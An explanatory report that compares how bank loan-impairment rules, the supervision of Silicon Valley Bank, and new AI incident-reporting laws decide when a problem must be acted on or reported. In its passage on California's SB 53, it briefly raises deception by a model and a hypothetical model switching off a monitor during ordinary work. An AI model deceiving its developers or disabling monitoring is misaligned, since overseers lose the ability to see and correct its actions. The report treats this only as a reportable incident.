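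### The presumptions at 30 and 90 days

A bank that relied on judgement alone could keep concluding that risk had not increased. IFRS 9 therefore includes two *rebuttable presumptions*, which hold unless the bank produces good evidence against them. The first is that credit risk has increased significantly if a payment is more than 30 days overdue. The second is that default occurs no later than 90 days after a missed payment, according to the Open Risk Manual's *Rebuttable Presumption*.

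Both presumptions are weaker than the supervisory 90-day backstop because the bank can rebut them. Suppose a payroll error at a large employer leaves 400 borrowers 35 days behind on their loans. If the bank can document the error and show that the borrowers have since been paid, it can keep their loans in Stage 1. The presumptions reverse the burden of proof, so that after day 30 the bank has to show that a loan has not deteriorated, instead of somebody else having to show that it has. An AI rule could likewise require a company to prove that its system is sound once complaints have continued for a set period.

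The 90-day presumption is needed partly because IFRS 9 does not define default. According to World Bank training material (2022), each lender must write a definition that matches how it manages credit risk internally. The IFRS Foundation's *Definition of default* reports that while the IASB was drafting the rules, its staff preferred a limit of 180 days and argued that a limit would make practice more consistent.

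A bank cannot treat the 30-day limit as its normal test. If forward-looking information is available without undue cost or effort, the bank has to use it as well as the payment record.

### One mortgage under both standards

An IFRS Foundation example about mortgages in a coal-mining region, with dates and invented figures added, shows how much the two standards can differ.

On 2 January, a bank lends a miner €100,000 to buy a house. It estimates a 1% chance that the miner will default within a year, in which case it would lose 20% of the loan. Under IFRS 9, the bank records an initial allowance of 1% × 20% × €100,000 = €200, while under IAS 39 it records none.

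On 12 February, the power station that buys most of the mine's coal announces that it will close on 30 June. The bank thinks there is an 80% chance that the mine will close too. It estimates that the risk of the miner ever defaulting is 30% if the mine closes and 5% if it stays open. The weighted risk is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%, so the lifetime allowance is €5,000 before discounting future losses.

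The mine does close on 30 June. The miner lives on redundancy pay until the autumn, misses the payment due on 1 October and makes none after that. The bank prepares accounts at the end of each quarter.

| Date of accounts | What the bank knows | IAS 39 | IFRS 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | The mine will probably close | No allowance | Stage 2, €5,000 |
| 30 June | The mine has closed, and the miner is still paying | Possible allowance for miners as a group | Stage 2, €6,000 |
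| 30 September | The miner is still paying | Possible allowance for miners as a group | Stage 2, €6,000 |
| 31 December | The loan is 91 days overdue | Allowance for this loan, €20,000 | Stage 3, €20,000 |

Under IAS 39, a bank that waited for the miner to miss a payment would recognise the loss 275 days later than under IFRS 9. Using the group test well would cut the delay to 91 days. A bold bank might have argued on 31 March that conditions in the coal industry had already worsened.

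Suppose a bank under IFRS 9 looks only at overdue payments. The loan passes the 30-day limit on 1 November, but by the next accounts, on 31 December, it has also passed the 90-day limit. Apart from the first €200, this bank gains nothing from the new standard. To act in March, it would have to know which customers work at the mine. In the IFRS Foundation's example, the bank knows because it asked for each borrower's industry on the mortgage application. An AI company would similarly need to record, before a fault appears, which products use which model.

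If the bank's estimate of 25% is right, three out of four miners in this position will never default. Their loans still belonged in Stage 2, which is for loans with a higher risk of default, whether or not the borrower eventually defaults.

### An experiment with 27 definitions

IFRS 9 does not specify how large an increase in risk has to be to count as significant. Banks commonly divide a loan's current estimated probability of default by their estimate from when they made the loan, and move the loan to Stage 2 if the ratio is above a threshold. In *Defining and comparing SICR-events for classifying impaired loans under IFRS 9*, Botha, Oberholzer and colleagues (2023) object that both estimates may be poor and that the threshold is arbitrary. They note that the EBA does not explain why it uses 200%.

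They propose defining the deterioration directly, in terms of missed payments, and training a statistical model to predict it. Their definitions have three settings:

- *Delinquency* is how many payments the borrower must be behind, either one or two.
- *Stickiness* is how many months in a row the borrower must be that far behind, from one to three.
- The *outcome period* is how far ahead the model has to predict, which is 3, 6, 9 or 12 months.

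These settings give 24 combinations. The researchers added three longer outcome periods (18, 24 and 36 months) to the simplest definition, for a total of 27.

They explain stickiness with an invented loan that goes into default when the borrower is three payments behind. The last row of the table below extends their example to a stickiness of three.

| Month | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
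| Payments behind | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (default) |
| Flagged with stickiness 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flagged with stickiness 2 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flagged with stickiness 3 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Requiring two months removes the false alarm in month 5 but delays the real alarm from month 7 to month 8. Requiring three months delays it until the loan is in default. A bank can recover some of this time by using a model to predict the flag instead of waiting for it.

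#### What persistence changed

The data came from the mortgages of one large South African bank between January 2007 and November 2019. For each definition, the researchers drew about 250,000 monthly observations, fitted a model to 70% of them and tested it on the rest. The models used facts about the loan, the borrower's payment record and the economy, such as inflation and household debt.

The table gives the results for borrowers one payment behind, with predictions nine months ahead. The accuracy score is the probability that the model ranks a loan that will meet the definition higher than one that will not, so 50% is no better than guessing.

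| Stickiness | Share of observations that met the definition | Standard deviation of the monthly share | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6.07% | 1.64 points | 86.5% |
| 2 months | 4.68% | 1.54 points | 88.0% |
| 3 months | 3.78% | 1.44 points | 88.9% |

Requiring arrears to persist made the predictions more accurate. For predictions only three months ahead, the score rose further, from 91.3% to 95.7%. But each model is scored against its own definition. The stricter definitions leave out short spells of arrears, which are hard to predict, so a higher score does not mean the bank catches more of the loans that will fail. When the researchers converted the nine-month predictions into yes-or-no decisions, the scores were 74.9%, 76.8% and 76.0%, so the third month brought no further gain.

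Under the stickier definitions, the predictions for an individual loan changed less over its life, and the share of flagged loans varied less from month to month. Botha and colleagues conclude that this share also became less sensitive to the 2008 crisis, and they found signs that it returned to normal more slowly afterwards. Part of the apparent stability comes from flagging fewer loans. From the one-month definition to the three-month one, the standard deviation of the flagged share fell by 12% while its average fell by 38%, so the share varied more relative to its average.

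The results for different outcome periods show more clearly why stability can be a bad sign. The flagged share was steadiest with outcome periods of 3 and 36 months, with standard deviations of 1.00 and 0.65 percentage points, against 1.81 at 12 months. These steadier measures failed to follow the rise in defaults in 2007 and 2008. The researchers prefer a nine-month outcome period as a compromise, or a stickiness of two with an outcome period of six or nine months.

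They also tested waiting for a second missed payment. At nine months ahead with no persistence requirement, this cut the share of flagged observations from 6.07% to 0.64%. Under these definitions, fewer loans were flagged than defaulted during the 2008 crisis, which defeats the purpose of a warning. The researchers take this as support for the 30-day presumption. Also requiring three months of persistence cut the share to 0.07%. The accuracy score fell to 71.3%, probably because the model had so few cases to learn from.

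#### Comparison with the usual method

Botha and colleagues then compared one of their best models with the ratio of default probabilities. For yes-or-no decisions, their model scored 76.8%. The ratio scored 66.4% when any increase counted as significant. With the EBA's threshold of 200%, it scored 52.4%, which is close to guessing.

The true gap may be smaller. The model was tested on predicting two consecutive months of arrears nine months ahead, while the ratio was tested on predicting one month of arrears one month ahead. The ratio also relied on a basic default-risk model with an accuracy score of 73.9%, and a bank with a better default-risk model might get better results from the ratio.

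The most important input in all the new models was the number of payments the borrower had missed. The change in default risk since the start of the loan, the basis of the IFRS 9 test, added nothing statistically significant. A day count and an evidence-based assessment therefore overlap more than the usual contrast between them suggests, because missed payments are among the best evidence.

The researchers also assumed that missing a deteriorating loan was six times as costly as flagging a sound one, and used that ratio to set the models' cut-off for each decision. They chose the ratio by expert judgement and experiment, and say that it needs more work. Stating the ratio is still useful, because every trigger rule implies one. A company that requires three confirmed injuries before it withdraws a chatbot has also weighed missed faults against false alarms, even if it never calculated a ratio.

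### Whether losses are recognised earlier in practice

The miner's mortgage shows that IFRS 9 allows banks to recognize losses much earlier, but in practice they may not do so. Botha and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Gaffney and McCann applied a 200% threshold to Irish mortgages from 2008 to 2015 and found that the share of loans in Stage 2 was highly sensitive to economic downturns. This is some evidence that the trigger responds to real trouble. But if the share rises during a downturn rather than before it, banks recognize losses only slightly earlier and have to set aside more money just as their profits are falling.

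The new standard also leaves managers much discretion. The UK's bank supervisor found in 2019 that banks used a range of thresholds for a significant increase in risk, even for different groups of loans. The IFRS Foundation's *Feedback analysis—Measuring expected credit losses* summarises what banks, investors and others told the IASB when it reviewed the standard. Almost all respondents commented on how banks measure expected losses. They reported no fatal flaws but said that practice varied, mainly in how banks used economic scenarios and in *post-model adjustments*, which are changes managers make to a model's output.

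Suppose a model gives an allowance of €40 million, and managers add €10 million because a large local employer is in trouble and the model has no data on it. IFRS 9 is meant to encourage this kind of early action. The same discretion lets managers set aside extra money in a good year and release it in a bad one, which makes profits look smoother than they are. An outsider may find it hard to tell which of these managers are doing.

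The IASB's *Post-implementation Review of IFRS 9—Impairment* (2024) left some matters for the next consultation on its work programme and took no further action on others. The absence of fatal flaws suggests that banks can apply the standard, but it does not establish that they recognise losses sooner. Establishing that would require applying both standards to the same real loans and comparing the recognition dates, as in the miner's case. The Irish result and the survey responses cannot replace such a comparison.

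### India's move to expected losses

India will make the change on 1 April 2027, under final rules the Reserve Bank issued on 27 April 2026. Reuters' *RBI finalises expected credit loss norms; rollout set for April 2027* (2026) reports that banks had asked for more time. The rules introduce the three stages, and loans still become non-performing at 90 days overdue. According to Mondaq's *RBI (Commercial Banks – Asset Classification, Provisioning And Income Recognition) Directions 2026*, the rules also include the 30-day presumption and exempt small finance banks, payment banks and local area banks.

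Indian supervisors will therefore have a stage for loans that have deteriorated but are not yet non-performing. Unlike special mention status, this stage need not depend on missed payments. Banks will have to set clear internal thresholds for a significant increase in risk, including for rating downgrades and a worsening economy.

Panda explains in *RBI to roll out ECL-based provisioning framework from April 2027* that banks can spread the effect of higher allowances on their capital over four years, until 31 March 2031. After the 2015 asset quality review, they had to absorb the whole cost at once.

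The cost is still large. Business Standard's *RBI to meet bank CEOs to review preparedness for ECL rollout* (2026) reports that State Bank of India, the country's largest bank, expects the transition to cost 195 billion rupees after tax. The Financial Express' *Banks seek ECL relief amid rising bond yields* reports that Canara Bank has raised its estimate from 100–120 billion rupees to 120–150 billion.

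These estimates cover more than hidden loan losses, because banks must also revalue bonds that they plan to hold until repayment, and bond prices fell in the autumn of 2026 as interest rates rose. In November, banks asked the Reserve Bank to delay the rules for these investments, preferably by about a year, or to change the valuation method. They also wanted lower provisioning percentages and a more gradual introduction, according to the Free Press Journal's *RBI To Meet Banks On Nov 12 Over ECL Provisioning Norms*. A week after the scheduled November 12 meeting, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank told bank directors to prepare for the new system to begin in April, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *'तकनीक और जोखिम पर ध्यान दीजिए'* (2026).

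## Silicon Valley Bank: ratings, capital thresholds and delayed action

Banks grade their own loans, and supervisors check the grades. When a whole bank becomes unsafe, the supervisor has to grade it. Unlike a bank admitting that a loan is bad, the supervisor loses no money by admitting a problem, but it has other reasons to wait. A downgrade can start a dispute with the bank, and it looks like a mistake if the bank then recovers.

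American supervisors grade banks using examiners' ratings, which draw on many kinds of evidence, and a separate set of categories based on measured capital. Neither led to timely action at Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender that failed in March 2023.

### Examiners' ratings and capital categories

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) describes both schemes and examines how the capital categories worked during the financial crisis.

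The examiners' ratings are called CAMELS, after the six areas they cover: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (the ability to pay out withdrawals) and sensitivity to market risk, such as a rise in interest rates. Examiners rate each area from 1 (best) to 5, then give the bank a composite rating on the same scale. They use judgement to set the composite rather than averaging the six ratings, so one serious weakness can count for more than the rest. A bank with a composite of 1 or 2 is in satisfactory condition, while one with a 4 or 5 goes on the problem list of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

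The capital categories belong to a scheme called *prompt corrective action*. Capital is roughly what would be left for a bank's owners after it had paid its debts, so it absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund do. These were the thresholds at the time of GAO's study:

| Category | Total capital, risk-weighted | Tier 1 (core) capital, risk-weighted | Core capital, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
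| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | |

A bank must meet all three ratios to qualify for either of the top two categories. If it qualifies for neither, it is undercapitalised and must submit a plan to restore its capital. The restrictions tighten as its capital falls further, and supervisors must generally close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days. This deadline limits how long supervisors can delay, unlike the 90-day rule for loans, which limits how long a borrower can be behind on payments.

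Congress created the scheme in 1991 because supervisors had hesitated in the past. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) reviewed 72 cases of banks that had trouble meeting capital standards and concluded that supervisors could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of them. Supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks. GAO recommended a "tripwire system" that would force supervisors to act on specific unsafe practices. Congress instead based the mandatory categories mainly on capital, although supervisors may also move a bank down a category if, after a hearing, they find it unsafe on other evidence.

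A bank's capital ratio is easy to measure but slow to reflect losses. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and $6 million of capital, and a property developer who owes it $3 million runs out of money. An examiner can lower the bank's asset-quality rating at once, but the capital ratio stays at 6% until the bank records the loss. The ratio then drops to about 3.1%, and the bank goes straight from well capitalised to undercapitalised. Any delay in recording the loss therefore delays the capital trigger.

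### Failures between 2006 and 2010

GAO studied January 2006 to September 2010, when 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse, and 270 of them failed. Another 25 banks failed without ever entering those categories. Supervisors said this was often because the banks ran short of cash before capital.

Only 30 of the 569 were still open, adequately capitalised and off the problem list at the end of the period. Most of the other survivors were still in trouble, though some might have recovered later. Few of these classifications were clearly false, but most came too late to help. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. Of the banks that passed through the scheme before failing, 40% entered it in one of the two lowest categories, so the first threshold gave no separate warning for them.

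All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the banks that had bypassed the scheme. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found that losses were one to three percentage points lower under the scheme, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Supervisors usually had earlier evidence:

| Warning | How common it was among failed banks | Median time before failure |
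|---|---|---|
| Place on a supervisor's watch list | 82.5% of 252 banks, within two years of failure | 631 days |
| At least one CAMELS area rated 3 | 76% of 292 banks | 459 days |
| Composite rating of 3 | Most banks skipped this grade | 508 days |

In 65% of cases, the composite rating skipped 3 in a single quarter, typically going from 2 to 4. Having many grades gives little extra warning if the classifier leaves a bank in a good grade until it belongs in a bad one.

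Financial data also gave early signals of bank failure. At the end of 2007, bad loans made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed and 1.0% at comparable healthy banks. In GAO's statistical model, a typical increase in bad loans (one standard deviation) raised the chance of failure within a year from 2.8% to 7.8%. More concentrated lending raised it from 2.8% to 3.7%, and holding more securities that the bank could sell quickly lowered it to 2.3%. For the banks that bypassed the capital thresholds, the model's average estimated failure risk in early 2008 was about 20%, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

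The watch-list and ratings figures cover only banks that failed, so they do not show how often banks that survived had the same warnings. GAO's rating counts allow a rough check. In March 2008, 593 banks had a composite rating of 3 or worse. Even if every failure in the study had come from this group, about half the group would have survived to September 2010. Closing banks because they were rated 3 would therefore have been a mistake in many cases, though some banks may have survived because supervisors stepped in.

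The evidence justified milder measures much earlier, but supervisors often failed to take them. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had faced no enforcement action before their last 180 days, not counting any under the capital scheme. One bank in GAO's case studies went on a watch list on 31 December 2007. Examiners lowered its rating from 2 to 4 on 1 December 2008, but the first enforcement action came only on 30 June 2009, three months before the bank became undercapitalised.

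GAO recommended that supervisors consider additional triggers, such as bad loans or concentrated lending. It acknowledged that a lower threshold would catch more troubled banks but also lead to more unnecessary interventions in healthy ones. Supervisors defended the existing scheme as a backstop when other measures stall. They said the 90-day limit gives potential buyers time to examine a failing bank, which leads to higher bids.

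### From the first downgrade to the failure

Silicon Valley Bank held the deposits of technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value and customers began to withdraw deposits. Most of these paper losses did not count against regulatory capital, so the bank still looked well capitalised and did not trigger the capital thresholds.

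That left the examiners' ratings. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* reports that supervisors rated the bank's governance satisfactory from 2017 to 2021 and described its funding as strong, although its balance sheet tripled in two years. The Federal Reserve (2023), the bank's federal supervisor, published a review of its own work in April 2023. The sequence below comes from that review, later reports and two supervisory letters.

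| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July 2022 | Supervisors present the delayed ratings for 2021 to the bank's board |
| August 2022 | They formally lower the composite rating and start work on an enforcement action |
| 15 November 2022 | They report a weakness in the bank's simulations of interest-rate risk and postpone the 2022 ratings to early 2023 |
| 31 December 2022 | The bank has 31 open supervisory findings |
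| January 2023 | Supervisors plan to lower the rating for market risk |
| 14 February 2023 | Staff brief the Federal Reserve's Board on rising interest rates, with reference to the bank |
| 8 March 2023 | The bank announces that it needs new capital, and depositors rush to withdraw their money |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank fails |

The enforcement action supervisors planned was a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to fix problems. Supervisors do not publish these agreements or enforce them with penalties. They still had not completed the memorandum when the bank failed, 232 days after they presented the lower ratings to its board.

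### Whether supervisors were waiting for evidence

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, who oversaw the review, said supervisors had delayed action to gather more evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* describes "the continued accumulation of evidence even as SVBFG deteriorated" (SVBFG was the bank's parent company).

The supervisors' letters support this only in part. In its August 2022 letter, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco said it had held back the 2021 ratings partly to assess the root causes of earlier findings, but also to take account of the stricter expectations for large banks that had begun to apply as Silicon Valley Bank grew.

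In the second delay, supervisors had findings to report but postponed the ratings for administrative convenience. In its *2022 CAMELS Exam* (2022), the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco told Silicon Valley Bank that the examination was complete and that the ratings would follow in the first quarter of 2023, together with those of its parent company, "to reduce redundancy".

The main evidence about the unfinished memorandum comes from interviews. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, quotes passages in which staff described a higher burden of proof for criticising banks, although no formal policy required one. The blogger calls these conclusions the review's most interesting and most "nebulous". The reviewers had less than seven weeks, and the Federal Reserve's *2023 April SVB Preface* (2023) acknowledges that they had the benefit of hindsight.

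The slow response has other explanations. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervisors were active but that management processes distracted them from the risks that could make the bank fail. The Federal Reserve had issued 54 findings since 2019, which fits this account because it shows that supervisors were willing to criticise the bank. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) found that supervision had not kept pace with Silicon Valley Bank's growth and complexity. According to ABA Banking Journal, the inspector general also concluded that supervisors had not properly scrutinised how rising interest rates affected the bank's investments.

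American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* puts more weight on inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest-rate increases than on the 2018 loosening of rules for mid-sized banks, which the review blames. Inflation and higher rates may help explain why the bank was in danger, but not why a memorandum took more than six months.

Supervisors appear to have missed the main risk for too long and acted slowly on the weaknesses they did find. A deadline could have helped only with the slow response.

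### Deadlines that bind the classifier

Without a time limit, an evidence-based trigger lets the supervisor postpone a decision indefinitely. Another quarter's accounts or another examination is always coming and may make the decision a little more accurate, so each delay can seem reasonable, and waiting never breaks the rule. Because CAMELS ratings are confidential, depositors and investors cannot press for a decision.

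A classifier's deadline runs from the day it learns of a problem. The deadline needs a default outcome, such as a move to the next worse grade, or the classifier can set a new date. The deadline should also start early. Under prompt corrective action, the 90-day period begins only when a bank is in the lowest category and most of its capital has gone. If supervisors had been required to act within 90 days of a composite rating of 4, the bank in GAO's case study would have faced an enforcement action by 1 March 2009, four months sooner than it did.

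At Silicon Valley Bank, a 90-day limit starting with the November letter would have required new ratings by 13 February 2023, 25 days before the bank failed. This would probably have been too late, since the bonds had already lost value and the news that the bank needed capital caused the final run. The same limit starting on 21 July 2022 would have expired on 19 October, leaving almost five months for repairs. The repairs would have helped only if supervisors had demanded action on interest rates and deposits as well as governance.

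Deadlines also cause problems. A supervisor who must decide on thin evidence will class more sound banks as unsafe, or will record "no change" to satisfy the rule. The supervisor may also avoid recording the first warning, because that would start the deadline period. A mild default reduces the harm from wrongly classing a bank as unsafe, because three months of closer supervision hurt a sound bank much less than closure would.

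The same kind of deadline would work for the medicine assistant. If the company had 14 days from the first complaint on 12 March to confirm or rule out a fault, it would have to restrict the assistant on 26 March unless it had shown that the answers were safe. The 90-day backstop would not apply until 1 June.

### The new standard for supervisory findings

American supervisors have since changed what counts as sufficient evidence. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the FDIC proposed a joint rule in October 2025 and adopted it on 27 August 2026. The rule takes effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

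The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) sets separate standards for *matters requiring attention*, which are findings that a bank must correct, and for "unsafe or unsound" practices, which can justify a formal order. Examiners may issue a matter requiring attention for a violation of banking law or for an imprudent practice. An imprudent practice qualifies only if it has caused material financial harm, "could reasonably be expected to" do so under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, or poses a material risk of loss to the insurance fund. To call a practice unsafe or unsound, examiners must generally show that harm is *likely* if the practice continues. The agencies refused to define "likely" as a percentage or to say how soon the harm must be expected.

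Weaker concerns become "supervisory observations", which a bank may ignore. Examiners can turn an observation into a mandatory finding only if something about the bank or its environment has changed, even if the bank has ignored the observation at several examinations. The rule therefore excludes a time-based trigger for these concerns.

Supporters told the agencies that many findings concerned paperwork and other non-financial matters, which took up bank employees' time. They expected a common standard to make findings more consistent and easier to appeal. Critics replied that poor procedures are often an early sign of financial trouble, and that waiting until harm is likely may leave too little time to prevent it. They also worried about unlikely but very damaging risks.

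The agencies argue that the standard for mandatory findings could have dealt with Silicon Valley Bank's risks, because a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. That is plausible, but supervisors already had the power to issue such findings and used it in November, and the new rule sets no deadline for acting on findings. The OCC concedes that the narrower standard could delay identifying risks, though it considers this unlikely and expects banks to save more than $100 million a year.

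The Federal Reserve, which supervised Silicon Valley Bank, did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

The CAMELS ratings may also change. In May 2026, the council that coordinates federal bank supervisors proposed their first update since 1996. Orrick's *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system* (2026) reports that the management rating would lose its special weight in the composite and depend on material financial risk. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026), critics are likely to object that less emphasis on management weaknesses could make supervision less effective.

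Much of the criticism of Silicon Valley Bank in mid-2022 concerned its governance. Under the proposal, examiners would have had to connect those weaknesses to a material financial risk before lowering the management rating. That requirement might have led them to examine the bond portfolio sooner, or it might have let the bank keep good ratings for longer.

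## AI incident reporting laws and a test on ten incidents

Supervisors had findings against Silicon Valley Bank but no deadline for acting on them. The new AI incident laws in Europe and the United States set deadlines as short as 24 hours, but only for reporting incidents to an authority. Of the rules compared here, only the EU AI Act also lets authorities have a system repaired or withdrawn.

### What starts a duty to report

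Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to *high-risk* AI systems, such as software that ranks emergency calls. The Act defines these systems mainly by their use. The other rules apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. In the EU, Article 55 separately requires these developers to report incidents, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to do so. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and New York's RAISE Act also covers frontier models.

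| Rule | What starts the duty | Evidence needed | Must harm have happened? | Reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | A causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one | Yes, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
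| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | A causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one | Mostly, but a serious cybersecurity breach also counts | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California, SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | For deception by a model, signs of materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, except for deception | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
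| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, as California defines it | As in California | As in California | 72 hours |

The EU standard of evidence is lower than the one in the medicine example, where a doctor had to confirm the danger and engineers had to reproduce it. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report immediately once it has established a causal link or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". For a death, the provider need only suspect a link. A low standard makes sense here because a mistaken report does far less harm than a mistaken withdrawal.

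The requirement of harm is stricter. In California, the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as an incident only if it results in actual harm, such as an injury. The exception is deception by a model, which can count without harm. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A developer that catches its model switching off a monitor during ordinary work may therefore have to report it even if nobody was hurt. An earlier version of New York's law tied incidents to disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The final version adopts California's definition.

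These duties mostly don't cover near misses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines rules in the EU and nineteen countries that have no leading AI developer. It identifies 27 provisions that require or recommend incident reporting, but none legally requires reporting a near miss. The EU code defines near misses but lets the developer judge whether one seriously undermines its case that the model is safe. If the developer decides it does, the EU's AI Office would learn of it soonest through an update to the developer's safety documents.

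### What applies in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones much of the EU's regime for high-risk systems. The rules on which systems count as high-risk, what standards they must meet and what their providers must do now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, they start on 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026.

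The amendment did not postpone Article 73 or Article 79, which deals with systems that present a risk. Both have formally applied since 2 August 2026. Article 73 probably has little effect so far, because it binds providers of high-risk systems and the rules that identify those systems do not yet apply.

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start will stay outside them unless the provider significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private company that releases a system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design may therefore never have to report an incident under Article 73. A large repair could bring the system under the rules, so the company has a reason to prefer a small one.

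The duties for general-purpose models already apply. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". That phrase sets no deadline, so the code's deadlines matter for the developers that have signed it. The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

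Under the amendment, a company that develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it will usually report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Sending these reports to one office could help officials notice when several products share a fault.

### Deadlines run after the trigger

Unlike the banks' 90 days, which are themselves a trigger, a 15-day deadline starts only after the trigger has applied.

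Suppose that in January 2028 a company releases a system that ranks emergency calls for an ambulance service. On 3 March, the system gives a call about a heart attack low priority, and the caller dies. The ambulance service reviews the call on 10 March and tells the company the same day. On 14 March, engineers find that the system ignored part of the caller's description, and they suspect this caused the delay.

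The company must now report immediately, and no later than 20 March, ten days after it learned of the death. If its investigation is still unfinished, it can meet the deadline with an incomplete report and add to it later. If the company reports on 14 March, the authority has until 21 March to take appropriate measures, because the Act allows seven days, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

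The system can be classed as impaired without waiting for a second death. The time-based trigger from the medicine example would have required unsafe results to continue until at least 1 June, so a single death would never have met it.

These laws also usually set shorter deadlines for more dangerous incidents. California, for example, allows 24 hours to report an imminent risk to life. By contrast, a loan becomes non-performing after 90 days however much the bank could lose.

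### When the EU can require repair or withdrawal

Article 20 of the AI Act comes closest to an evidence-based trigger that a company must apply to itself. A provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, even if no incident has happened. However, the article is among the postponed rules, and the company itself judges whether its system is at fault, although it loses money if it finds a fault.

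Under Article 79, an authority must evaluate a system when it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 79*). If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority requires corrective action, which can include withdrawal or recall. If the company does not do enough, the authority can provisionally restrict or prohibit the system (European Commission, *Article 79*).

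This procedure does not require harm or a repeated fault. Its weak point is the phrase "sufficient reason", which lets the authority keep gathering evidence before acting, as the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank did. It will also have limited use for high-risk systems until December 2027, because the authority checks a system against the Act's requirements and most of those for high-risk systems do not apply until then. According to a recital that Springlex reproduces, the procedure also covers prohibited systems and systems that break the Act's transparency rules, so it will probably be used on those first.

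One new EU ban sets an unusually clear standard of evidence. Since 2 December 2026, providers have been banned from marketing AI systems that generate sexual images of children or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, as well as any system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".

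The ban therefore concerns what a system can be made to do, so investigators don't need to find a victim or count incidents. If testers can repeatedly obtain such an image with ordinary requests, investigators have much of the evidence they need. The remaining dispute will be over which safeguards are adequate. The regulation refers to the state of the art, and providers are expected to correct misuse that they observe or others report.

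### South Korea and India

South Korea's financial supervisor asks for much less evidence. In its 2026 guidelines, as Schwab and colleagues describe them, it asks financial companies to report immediately if an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has occurred or *may* occur. Suppose a bank discovers that its lending model misreads a new type of payslip, and knows that several competitors use the same model. Under the guidelines, it can report the problem before any applicant has been wrongly refused a loan.

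The guidelines are voluntary, though, and set no reporting deadline in days and no penalty for failing to report. South Korea also has a general AI statute with binding duties, but it did not create a channel for reporting serious incidents. In August 2026 the government was consulting on a draft notification that covered the most capable systems and might fill part of this gap.

India focuses on making companies willing to report. A committee advising the Reserve Bank of India recommended in 2025 that financial supervisors take a "tolerant, good-faith approach to encourage timely disclosure". The country's AI governance guidelines also propose a national incident database with no threat of penalties. Schwab and colleagues found that 19 of the 27 reporting provisions they examined specify no consequence for failing to report, but that only India left penalties out on purpose.

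Experience in other industries supports this choice. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power. They found that few schemes try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because people who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer information. They suggest a separate scheme for each aim.

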